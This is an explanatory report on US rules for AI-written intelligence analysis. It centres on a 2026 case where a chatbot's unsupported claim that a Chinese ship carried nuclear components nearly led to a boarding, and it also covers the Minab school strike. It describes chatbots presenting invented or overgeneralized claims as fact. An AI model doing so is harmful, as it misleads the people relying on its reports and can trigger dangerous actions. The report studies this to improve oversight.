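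An analyst could raise two objections to being held to Directive 203. The first is that the report was not all-source analysis. That would be hard to argue about a document that combined intercepts with public information, but more plausible if the report was presented as signals intelligence alone. The Pentagon has a separate instruction for signals intelligence but restricts access to the text, so outsiders can't compare it with Directive 203.

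The instruction requires analysts to follow the standards only "as appropriate to the level and type of analysis being performed", so a short report for a unit in the field can be simpler than a long study for the president. But it would be strange to use that flexibility to leave out the basis for a claim that could send armed troops onto a foreign ship.

The case for applying Directive 206 to SOCPAC is weaker, because the instruction doesn't mention it. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires proper sourcing under Directive 206 in all analytic products, but it is also a directive for the Intelligence Community. Part of Directive 206 applies to SOCPAC indirectly, because Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their sources as Directive 206 prescribes. Both directives may have applied in full if the analyst was a Defense Intelligence Agency employee working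 at SOCPAC, because that agency belongs to the Intelligence Community.

At the Department of Defense, the under secretary for intelligence and security oversees the policy on these standards. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, or another senior official the director chooses, monitors whether analysis across the department meets them. An inspector general could start with these two offices to find out whether anyone had enforced the standards at SOCPAC.

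### An invented example

The following report is invented, including its sources. It shows how an analyst could have written about a suspicious cargo while following the standards.

> The ship is probably carrying vacuum pumps for food-packing plants in Iran. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have few sources and the most important one is ambiguous. The manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps without model numbers (source 1, a copy that the shipping agent filed on 2 April). On 5 April an employee of an Iranian trading company asked a supplier when "the special pumps" would arrive (source 2, an intercepted call in which nobody named the ship). The company usually buys for food producers, but in 2019 it bought equipment for a uranium enrichment contractor (source 3, a public sanctions notice). We assume that the caller meant the pumps on this ship. If that is wrong, the call is not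 evidence about the cargo. Uranium enrichment also requires vacuum pumps. We think it unlikely that these pumps are for enrichment, but their model numbers could change our view. This is our first report on the ship.

A full version would also have endnotes with the details needed to find each source. An officer who read even this short version would know that a nuclear connection was a real possibility, since "unlikely" can mean a chance of up to 45%. The officer would also know that the quickest way to learn more was to get the model numbers, which might not require boarding the ship.

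Suppose an analyst gave the same three sources to a chatbot, received the answer "The ship is carrying components for a nuclear weapons program", and passed it on without support.

| Test | The invented report | The chatbot's unsupported conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source quality | Describes each source and its main weakness | Gives no source, so readers can't judge its quality |
| Uncertainty | Uses "probably" and explains the low confidence | States the claim as certain, which goes beyond the top of ODNI's scale |
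| Evidence and judgment | Identifies the assumption that links the call to the ship | Turns that assumption and a guess about the pumps' purpose into a fact |
| Alternatives | Considers both food packing and enrichment | Leaves out the ordinary use of the same goods |
| Logic | Lets readers follow the steps and disagree with them | Offers no steps to check |
| Citations | Points to three originals | Points to nothing that a reader could look up |

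The chatbot's answer would still do well on some of Directive 203's other standards, because it is clear, puts the main message first and is highly relevant to a commander. These qualities make a false claim more dangerous, since a busy reader is more likely to act on it.

If the analyst asked a chatbot to write up the finding as a formal report, it could also add the missing confidence level, paragraph on alternatives and descriptions of sources in the right style, without any new evidence for the conclusion. Someone checking only whether the report had the required parts would then approve it. But in the invented case, anyone who read the intercepted call would quickly see that nobody in it had mentioned a weapon.

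The report on the Chinese ship is not public, so its text can't be checked for breaches of these rules. The false conclusion doesn't prove that the analyst broke them, because Directive 203 requires the most accurate judgment that the available information allows, and such a judgment can still be wrong. CNN's account suggests that this analyst was not careful, since officials found the mistake once they looked into the report. But the report might have included warnings that readers ignored, or the analyst might have left out the sources under the exception for urgent operations.

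## What rules on using chatbots for intelligence analysis were public?

The most specific public rule in the spring of 2026 came from a framework that the Biden administration had published alongside NSM-25, its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI. Under the framework, agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. President Trump revoked NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, probably after the ship episode. The other public rules on AI were mostly broad principles or applied to organizations other than SOCPAC. The AI rules all supplemented the general standards for intelligence reports, and none gave SOCPAC's analysts a procedure for checking a chatbot's answer.

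American agencies were using generative AI, which produces new text or images, before any of these rules existed. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2019 a contractor called Rhombus Power used it to summarize evidence for potential criminal cases, in an operation coordinated by the Defense Intelligence Agency's director of AI. The Pentagon adopted its first ethical principles for AI in 2020.

### NSM-25 and its framework

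NSM-25's full title, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, mentions both harnessing AI for national security and fostering its "safety, security, and trustworthiness". The memorandum mainly set goals, while its companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, contained the detailed limits.

The framework covered AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes government computer systems for intelligence work, military command or classified information. A chatbot approved to handle secret intercepts would have been running on such a system. The Pentagon, which includes SOCPAC, had to follow the framework.

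Some uses of AI were banned. Among other things, agencies could not use it to:

- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- replace the human in steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons
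- circulate reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output, without a warning that let readers recognize this

Other uses were "high-impact", meaning agencies could go ahead if they took precautions. A use generally counted as high-impact if AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, civil liberties or safety, among other things. The listed examples included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and using AI as the sole means of producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis.

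An agency could let AI write an intelligence analysis by itself, but it had to warn readers and take the precautions required for high-impact uses. Before using the system, the agency had to assess the risks and expected benefits, test the system in realistic conditions, and have it evaluated by people who had not developed it. After that, the agency had to monitor the system, train its operators, and make clear which humans were accountable for decisions based on its output. The agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these precautions.

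### Did the framework cover the false report?

The answer depends on the word "solely". A person at SOCPAC chose the question, accepted the answer and had AI write it up, so the report was probably not produced solely by AI. But the rule about warnings concerned what a report is based on, and a person can send out a report based solely on a chatbot's answer.

How the rule applied would have depended on what the analyst checked, which isn't public. The following cases are hypothetical.

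| What the analyst did before sending the report | Based solely on AI output? | Warning needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Read the chatbot's answer and found it plausible | Probably | Probably |
| Compared the answer with the manifest but not the intercepts | Arguably not | Probably not |
| Compared it with both | No | No |

The rule is weak in the third case, because an analyst who looked briefly at one document might not have to warn anyone, even if the error was in another. A better rule would require a warning whenever a major judgment is based on an AI answer that nobody has fully checked.

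The precautions for high-impact uses might still have applied, because a chatbot's answer was a principal basis for preparing to board a Chinese ship. But an agency has to recognize a high-impact use in advance. If SOCPAC had approved the chatbot for summarizing documents, perhaps nobody expected that aircraft would be launched because of its output.

A warning would probably have helped, because it could have prompted officials to look into the report sooner. Still, people don't always discount an answer because they know it came from an AI. Defense One (2026) described Wharton business school research in which people relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. An instruction such as "Do not act on this until someone has read the intercepts" would therefore be more useful than an "AI-generated" label.

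### When did Trump revoke the framework?

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and told officials to review the policies that had come from it. These included NSM-25, so agencies had reason to doubt that it would last. But it formally stayed in place until 5 June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum doesn't name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, since the framework came out with NSM-25 and got its authority from NSM-25.

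The framework was therefore probably in force when the analyst wrote the report. Lillis and Cohen dated the episode only to "this spring". If spring means March to May, the whole season fell before the revocation. If it means 20 March to 20 June, 77 of the 93 days did, which gives about an 83% chance that the framework was in force, assuming every day was equally likely.

This weakens the three Democratic senators' criticism of the revocation, which IANS reported. If the analyst wrote the report before 5 June, the revocation can't have contributed to it. A better question for Hegseth is whether his department was still following the framework that spring. He could not revoke a president's memorandum, but his staff may have stopped paying attention to a document they expected Trump to cancel.

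The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet about the new memorandum, said NSM-25 was replaced mainly because it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on a single vendor. Dependence on one vendor is a real problem, given the Pentagon's reliance on Claude for classified work, but NSM-25 did not require agencies to buy from one company. Neither complaint justifies dropping the rule on warnings, which is politically neutral and would add perhaps a sentence to a report.

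### What replaced it?

NSPM-11 requires agencies to make the newest models broadly available "without delay". They must also set up "rigorous" testing and ensure that AI systems are reliable, which the memorandum defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". The reliability requirement could cover a chatbot that misreads a manifest. But the public text has no rule about AI-written intelligence reports, such as a requirement to label or check them.

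The memorandum makes commanders accountable mainly on matters of censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy. A commander could meet all of those obligations and still send out a false report about a ship.

Trump left most of the detail for later:

- By 3 September, officials were to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due by the same date.
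- By 3 October, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to propose standard methods for testing AI, draft a joint strategy for managing its risks, and set up training that covers its limitations.

Trump canceled the old framework at once but allowed 90 days for the new policy, so the government may have had no general public rule on AI-written intelligence analysis for up to three months. If the ship episode happened in mid-June, it fell within that period. It is unclear whether officials met either deadline.

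NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures, including accidental ones, but the published sections never use the term. It may be left over from an earlier draft, or the classified annex may use it. Instructions on what to do after an AI error would have been directly relevant to the false report on the ship.

Commentators disagreed about whether Trump had loosened or tightened the rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that agencies got little information on how to protect civil liberties in practice. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in this memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week. Klare was comparing June with the start of Trump's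 term, when the president had given AI companies a fairly free hand.

Small Wars Journal's description fits AI-written intelligence better, because Trump removed a specific rule and left its replacement to a policy that did not yet exist. That policy could still be fairly strict. Trump wanted it to resemble the rules for ordinary federal agencies where appropriate, and those rules also require testing and human oversight for high-impact uses of AI.

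The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected the memorandum's main principles to become requirements in government contracts. Such requirements could force a supplier to deliver a more reliable model, but they would not make an analyst open the original intercepts.

In *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic*, published by his office, Senator Mark Warner called on Congress to pass "strong, binding" rules for AI in national security. The fate of NSM-25 supports his case, because a president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum with a signature but needs Congress to repeal a law. But Congress changes laws slowly, and a detailed law about chatbots could be out of date within a year.

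### Rules for the intelligence agencies

In 2020 the Intelligence Community adopted ethical principles for AI. Under these principles, agencies should use human judgment, take steps to reduce bias, and be appropriately open about their use of AI with the people who read their intelligence. Concealing that a chatbot had supplied a report's main conclusion would be hard to reconcile with that openness. But the principles don't specify how much an analyst must disclose or check.

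The community also has a directive on AI, Directive 505. ODNI numbers its directives by subject and groups this one with those on information technology, not with Directives 203 and 206 on analysis. Directive 505 applies to the community's own agencies, so it would clearly have covered this analyst only if he or she worked for one of them. The Pentagon instruction that extends Directive 203 to military commands last changed before Directive 505 existed, so it can't have been written with that directive in mind.

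The public rule that comes closest to covering individual reports is the December 2024 supplement to Directive 206, which covers how analysts document their use of an AI tool. But the supplement is about citing open-source information, and the chatbot in the ship episode also drew on secret intercepts. An analyst could have correctly documented the open-source part of the chatbot's answer without telling readers how the chatbot had interpreted the intercepts.

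The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, was already circulating some intelligence reports that machines had produced without human involvement. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said publicly that the agency labeled these reports with a standard template so readers would know how it had made them.

The template shows that labeling was practical well before the ship episode, even at an agency that uses AI heavily. However, it was for fully automated reports. Other organizations that copied it unchanged would not label a report by an analyst who had simply accepted a chatbot's answer. Readers may need the warning more for that kind of report than for an automated one, because an analyst's involvement suggests that somebody has checked the contents.

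### The Pentagon's own rules

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two of them are relevant to the false report. Personnel must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use AI. Systems must also have well-defined uses, and the department must test them for those uses.

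Under the first principle, an analyst can't excuse a false report by blaming the chatbot. The second could make superiors partly responsible too, for example if SOCPAC gave its analysts a chatbot that nobody had tested on cargo documents. Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" in January 2026, but in September gCaptain's article on the ship still described the older principles as the Pentagon's policy.

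The Pentagon had known about hallucinations for years. It set up a task force on generative AI in August 2023, and participants in hackathons run by its AI office found false answers and biases in programs built on language models. In September 2023 the Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial chatbots for operations until the service had approved suitable security controls. Users were also supposed to check the facts in a chatbot's output.

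That advice is about as close as the Pentagon's public documents come to the check that was missing in the ship episode. But it applied to the Navy and the Marine Corps, and SOCPAC draws its staff from all the services, so an Army or civilian analyst there would have had no obvious reason to read it. It is also unclear how much weight the advice still carried after December 2025, when Hegseth told the whole department to start using chatbots.

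An anonymous source described a list of prohibited uses for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main chatbot service. The list included evaluating threats without human validation. Deciding whether a ship is carrying nuclear components is a threat evaluation, but the analyst probably used another tool for the secret intercepts, and that tool may have had different rules. "Human validation" is also vague. It could mean comparing each claim with its source, or reading the answer and agreeing with it.

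Congress had also acted, but on a slower timetable. The defense authorization act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team has until June 2027 to write a common framework for those assessments. Its work could help the department choose better chatbots, but it came too late to help SOCPAC's analyst.

The Pentagon was also using AI for other official writing. The June article *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) warned about error-ridden AI text that people had not properly vetted. It cited a report on AI in business, published by the consulting firm KPMG, that had numerous AI-generated errors in its case studies. Readers usually have time to correct a false case study before anybody gets hurt, but officers planning to stop a ship may have only hours to find an error.

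### The public rules compared

| Rule | Date | Who must follow it | What it requires on checking or disclosure | Status in spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon's AI principles | February 2020 | The whole department | Judgment and care by users, testing for defined uses | In force |
| Intelligence Community's AI principles | 2020 | Its member agencies | Human judgment, appropriate openness with readers | No known withdrawal |
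| Navy advice on chatbots | September 2023 | Navy and Marine Corps | Users check the facts in the output | Unclear |
| NSM-25 framework | October 2024 | Agencies with national security systems, including the Pentagon | Warning on analysis based solely on AI, testing and human oversight for high-impact uses | In force until 5 June |
| Supplement to Directive 206 | December 2024 | Intelligence Community | Documentation of AI tools when citing open-source information | Apparently in force |
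| Directive 505 | After 2020 | Intelligence Community | General governance of AI | Apparently in force |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's template | By June 2025 | That agency | Label on fully automated reports | Already introduced |
| GenAI.mil list of prohibited uses | December 2025 | Users of the service | Human validation of threat evaluations, according to an anonymous source | Applied to a service for unclassified work only |
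| Defense authorization act | December 2025 | The Pentagon | Common framework for assessing models | Framework not due until June 2027 |
| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Agencies with national security roles, including the Pentagon | Rigorous testing, with details to follow | Signed on 5 June |

### Was there a common standard for checking AI output?

Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government used different tools, under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post. The public documents mostly support this account, but they also show that agencies had some common rules. The framework gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the same rule on warnings and the same list of precautions for high-impact uses.

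However, the framework let each agency decide how to carry out those precautions. For example, one command could meet a requirement for "human oversight" by having a second analyst read the original intercepts, while another could accept the first analyst's signature.

It also matters whether "verification" means checking the model or checking its answers. Suppose a chatbot correctly interprets 98% of the cargo documents in a demanding test. If analysts ask it about 200 ships, it will still be wrong about roughly four of them, and the test can't show which four. Somebody has to check the answers, especially those that could lead to a boarding. Most of the public rules dealt with the model, the user's general responsibilities or the label.

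NSPM-11 offers some official support for CNN's sources, because Trump would have had little reason to ask for standard testing methods if satisfactory ones had already been in use everywhere. But that request concerns tests of AI systems, so it doesn't show whether SOCPAC had a good procedure for checking reports.

A shared procedure for checking chatbot answers could be simple. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). In the ship episode, the chatbot had already combined several sources, so its answer could have looked as if it had passed such a check. To check it properly, the analyst or a colleague would have had to read the manifest and the intercepts separately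 and judge what each showed without the chatbot's interpretation.

Agencies could follow a shared minimum procedure for reports that could lead to the use of force, add to it as needed, and handle routine work as they liked. This would meet two reasonable objections to using the same procedure everywhere. An analyst summarizing foreign newspapers doesn't need the same safeguards as one whose report might lead to a ship being boarded, and different tools fail in different ways.

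### What was not public?

Much of the guidance on military intelligence is secret, so SOCPAC may have had better rules than the public documents suggest. NSM-25 had a classified annex, and agencies could issue their own classified instructions. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed checklist could reveal which intercepts analysts trust and help an adversary plant false information. But publishing a basic requirement that a second person check AI output would reveal very little.

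The most important missing document is whatever guidance SOCPAC gave its own analysts. It could show whether they were allowed to use a chatbot on signals intelligence, whether they had to disclose that use, and who had to approve a report before its release. Special Operations Command or Indo-Pacific Command could also have set rules for SOCPAC. If a local rule required a second person to read the intercepts and the analyst skipped that step, much of the blame would shift to the analyst and the immediate supervisors. If there was no such rule, more of the blame would fall on the people who encouraged analysts to use chatbots without setting one.

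The rules for the chatbot the analyst used are also unknown, because CNN could not identify it. An approved government system would normally come with user instructions and a record of its testing. Putting secret material into a public chatbot would have been a serious security violation regardless of any rule on AI.

It is also unclear how far the Pentagon had carried out the framework before Trump revoked it. The department would have had to decide whether chatbots for intelligence analysis counted as high-impact, and its chief AI officer might have waived some of the precautions. The department had not published the full terms of its contracts for AI on classified networks when Warren asked Hegseth for them in July. Those terms could show whether the suppliers had to report errors in their models.

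## Did fast adoption cause the error, or something else?

There are three main explanations for the false report on the Chinese ship, and all three could be true. The technical explanation is that chatbots sometimes invent claims when they combine sources. The human explanation is that the analyst, and anyone else who handled the report, failed to check it. The policy explanation is that the Pentagon pushed its staff to use AI while weakening the checks on it. The public evidence is stronger for the first two. CNN described a wrong answer and a missed chance to catch it, but nobody has published the orders the analyst was working under.

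### The technical explanation

A language model generates plausible text, so its answer can include unsupported sentences even when most of it reflects the documents it received. Suppose the manifest lists industrial valves and an article mentions that uranium plants use similar valves. The model may then write "The ship is carrying valves for a uranium plant" because it sounds natural after those two facts, even though neither document supports it.

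*From Single to Multi* (Belem and colleagues, 2025) gave five models sets of news articles or conversations and asked for a summary of the material on a particular topic. By the paper's count, up to 75% of the content of the summaries was unsupported on average. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because when people examined more than 700 of the statements, most errors came from ignoring instructions or being too general. In a more relevant test, the models were asked about topics that did not appear in the documents, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still wrote a summary 44% of the time. An analyst who asked a similar model about nuclear components in a harmless set of papers could have received a confident answer even though the papers never mentioned them.

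For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested four popular chatbots on questions about the news, a task closer to open-source research. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed roughly 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and major inaccuracies, including invented details, in 20%.

Models do better when they only have to summarize one document. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported claims. On the harder set of about 7,700 documents it adopted in November 2025, the best models made such claims in a few percent of summaries, but several leading models did so in more than 10%.

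None of these rates gives the chance that the analyst's chatbot would be wrong. The analyst's documents were different from those in the studies, better models had come out by the spring of 2026, and it isn't known which model the analyst used. But the studies show that the error CNN described was an ordinary one for this technology, so tampering isn't needed to explain it.

The analyst's second use of AI may have made the error worse. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals to see how often the summaries turned a limited finding into a broad one. Three of the ten models did this in 26% to 73% of cases, and AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain such generalizations. Asking the models to be accurate made them overgeneralize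 more.

If something similar happened here, the chatbot's first answer may have included a caveat that disappeared when the analyst had AI rewrite it as a formal report. For example, "these items could have a nuclear use" might have become "the ship is carrying nuclear components". CNN's account suggests that the chatbot misidentified the cargo in its first answer, so the rewriting probably didn't cause the error, but it could have removed the last signs that the claim was a guess.

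The technical explanation would fail if the source material was misleading. A careful person reading a false manifest and an ambiguous intercept might have reached the same conclusion. American intelligence made a similar mistake about the Yinhe without using a chatbot.

### The human explanation

The analyst's job was to make sure that the evidence supported the report, whatever tool had written it. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), the underlying information about the manifest came from SOCPAC itself. If so, the analyst probably could have looked at it or asked a colleague who had, which makes the failure harder to excuse.

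Torres (2026), in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, writes that several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts tended to rely on chatbots uncritically, and that this analyst sent the report out without further verification. Her article is a weaker source. Israel National News' fuller account includes neither point, and Torres changes the words inside quotation marks, from "almost started a war" to "nearly sparked a war". The analyst's age and experience aren't public.

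Research on automation bias suggests that many people would have made the same mistake. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a study of the bias in national security, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first guess, saw advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer.

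People with almost no experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those with a little knowledge followed it too readily, and the tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Responses also depended on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. The participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures, so the results may not apply to trained analysts reading text. If they do, staff who have just received chatbots and a short course are in about the worst position, because they trust AI without knowing enough to tell when they shouldn't.

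Later experiments used chatbots and, in one case, professionals. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT on every case, while the others got advice with deliberate errors in three. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but average scores were about 85% with correct advice and 73% with the flawed version. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that it didn't stop flawed advice from lowering scores.

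In a January 2026 paper, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school reported three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers and could ask a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first experiment, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with working alone. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Time limits and payments for correct answers changed the scores but did not remove the effect. The researchers did not tell participants which answers were false, so the experiments mainly show that people often fail to notice errors, and Defense One went too far in suggesting that these people knew the AI was wrong.

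A Princeton paper from February 2026, which Defense One also mentions, is about how a chatbot can reinforce a person's existing suspicion. In the paper's experiment, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers from examples. Participants who got their examples from an ordinary chatbot became more confident but rarely found the rule, because the examples tended to fit their existing guesses. Participants who saw unbiased examples found it about five times as often. An analyst who already suspected the ship and asked "Could this cargo support a nuclear program?" might likewise have received an answer that reinforced the suspicion.

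These studies make the analyst's mistake more understandable, but they don't show that it was unavoidable. Many participants rejected bad advice. Once officials looked into the report on the ship, they found the error in time to stop the boarding, so someone had access to the evidence needed to catch it.

### The policy explanation

The policy explanation is that pressure to use AI led analysts to put more questions to chatbots, and weaker checks let more wrong answers through. There is good evidence that Hegseth applied this pressure and weakened testing, but no public evidence that either affected this analyst.

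Research on automation bias gives some support to a link between fast adoption and the error. If people rely more on an adviser they believe is highly competent, official enthusiasm for AI can affect how carefully they check its output. The Pentagon told its staff that AI should be their "teammate", which does not convey that every claim it makes needs checking.

However, analysts were using chatbots well before Hegseth took office. In May 2024, the Associated Press (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used a generative AI tool for open-source information. The agencies also knew that AI output could be false. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, had compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" (Associated Press, 2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agencies wanted new tradecraft and training to deal with false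 output. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, warned that AI summaries could be "full of lies" and that analysts might come to use the technology as a crutch.

AI use has also grown in agencies that Hegseth does not run. The CIA used AI to create its first "autonomous intelligence report", according to a Politico article quoted by Liberty Nation, a conservative site. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, expected AI's role in its analysis to grow. So an error like the one at SOCPAC could have happened under a different defense secretary or in a different agency, though Hegseth's policy may still have made it more likely.

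If the policy caused the error, it most plausibly did so by weakening review. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that adding AI to intelligence work is much easier than redesigning how people review the resulting products and come to trust them. If SOCPAC's analysts began to write faster while the same few people reviewed their work, each report would have received less attention, even if no one had removed a check.

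### How the causes can combine

Technology, people and policy affect different steps of the same process, so their effects multiply. The numbers below are invented to show how.

| Situation | Chatbot answers used in reports per month | Answers with a serious false claim | Share caught before release | False claims that get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before a push to use AI | 500 | 2%, or 10 | 90% | 1 |
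| Twice as much use | 1,000 | 2%, or 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Twice as much use and hurried checking | 1,000 | 2%, or 20 | 80% | 4 |
| The same, with a better model | 1,000 | 1%, or 10 | 80% | 2 |

In the third row, four times as many false claims get out as in the first, even though the chatbot is equally reliable in both. An investigator who looked at one of those claims would find a wrong answer and a person who missed it, and might conclude that policy played no part. The effect of policy would be visible only in the total. For the same reason, the ship episode alone can't show that Hegseth's push had no effect.

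In the fourth row, a better model halves the number of errors, as supporters of fast adoption would hope, but this only offsets the effect of hurried checking. To get back to one error a month, the command would also have to restore the old standard of review.

### Was the ship episode isolated?

CNN reported that similar hallucinations had happened elsewhere in US intelligence, but the claim appears to come from one person. Israel National News attributes it to "one source", who told CNN that such errors were not isolated incidents since AI tools began spreading through the government. The Maritime Executive and Torres credit it to "sources". One source is more likely, because Israel National News is careful elsewhere in its article to distinguish how many sources gave different details.

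The claim is almost certainly true in a weak sense. If 2,000 analysts each asked a chatbot one question per working day and one answer in 1,000 contained an invented fact, they would get about ten invented facts a week. Most would do no harm, because the analyst would notice or the question would not matter.

It would be much more serious if invented facts had repeatedly reached disseminated intelligence products, or if other units had begun to act on them. The source's remark, as retold, doesn't make clear whether either had happened, and none of the retellings describes a second case. The lack of other public examples is weak evidence that there were none, since agencies normally keep their mistakes secret and the public only learned about the ship months later from a leak.

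The three Democratic senators and two House Democrats who wrote about the ship cited that error alongside a much deadlier one, the strike on a school in Minab. The strike did involve AI, but the error was different.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. President Trump blamed Iran, but American investigators soon thought US forces were probably responsible.

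American records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, which it had once been. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation of why the records were out of date. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the military's official targeting database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

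The official database's faults began long before Hegseth's strategy. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or even 20 years old.

Commanders can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. It isn't clear whether Central Command used it for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career field and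 said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill jobs in it.

#### What role did AI have?

Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that included Claude. The Decoder reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The accounts differ on how many of the targets came from the software, but in both the pace was about one target every 86 seconds. Many people were working at once and had prepared some targets in advance, but the pace still left little time to reconsider any one of them.

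In March, the available evidence pointed away from AI as the cause of the Iran school strike. Military Times cited a CNN report that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quoted former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. But Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

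Bloomberg's September investigation gave AI a larger role, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays these findings. Its headline goes well beyond them, since the Pentagon has not officially blamed AI and the officials named several other causes.

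The accounts from March and September can both be true. Maven could have recommended the school because a human-maintained database still listed it as a naval facility, and people could then have trusted the recommendation too much. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he also believed a human had made the final decision. But human approval doesn't show whether people trusted the recommendation too much, because a person can approve a target without studying it carefully.

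The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own account. It began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on 13 July that members of Congress wanted to see the results. The Pentagon had still not published them on 23 October.

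Since the strike on the school, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using more AI for verification is a reasonable response to an outdated database. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check might have prevented the strike.

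#### How many people died?

| Source | Deaths | Who the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Decoder | About 120 | Children |
| Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, citing Bloomberg | At least 123 | Children |
| Albergotti, in March | More than 150 | Everyone |
| EconoTimes, citing a UN mission | 157 | Everyone |
| PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) | 168 | Civilians |
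| Particle.news | About 175 to 180 | Everyone |

Much of the difference arises because some sources count only children, but the totals for everyone still range from just over 150 to about 180. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and Iran has an interest in a high figure. The UN mission's count of 157 is probably the best available, since the mission belonged to neither side. The mission also reported grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

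#### Why outdated data is a different fault

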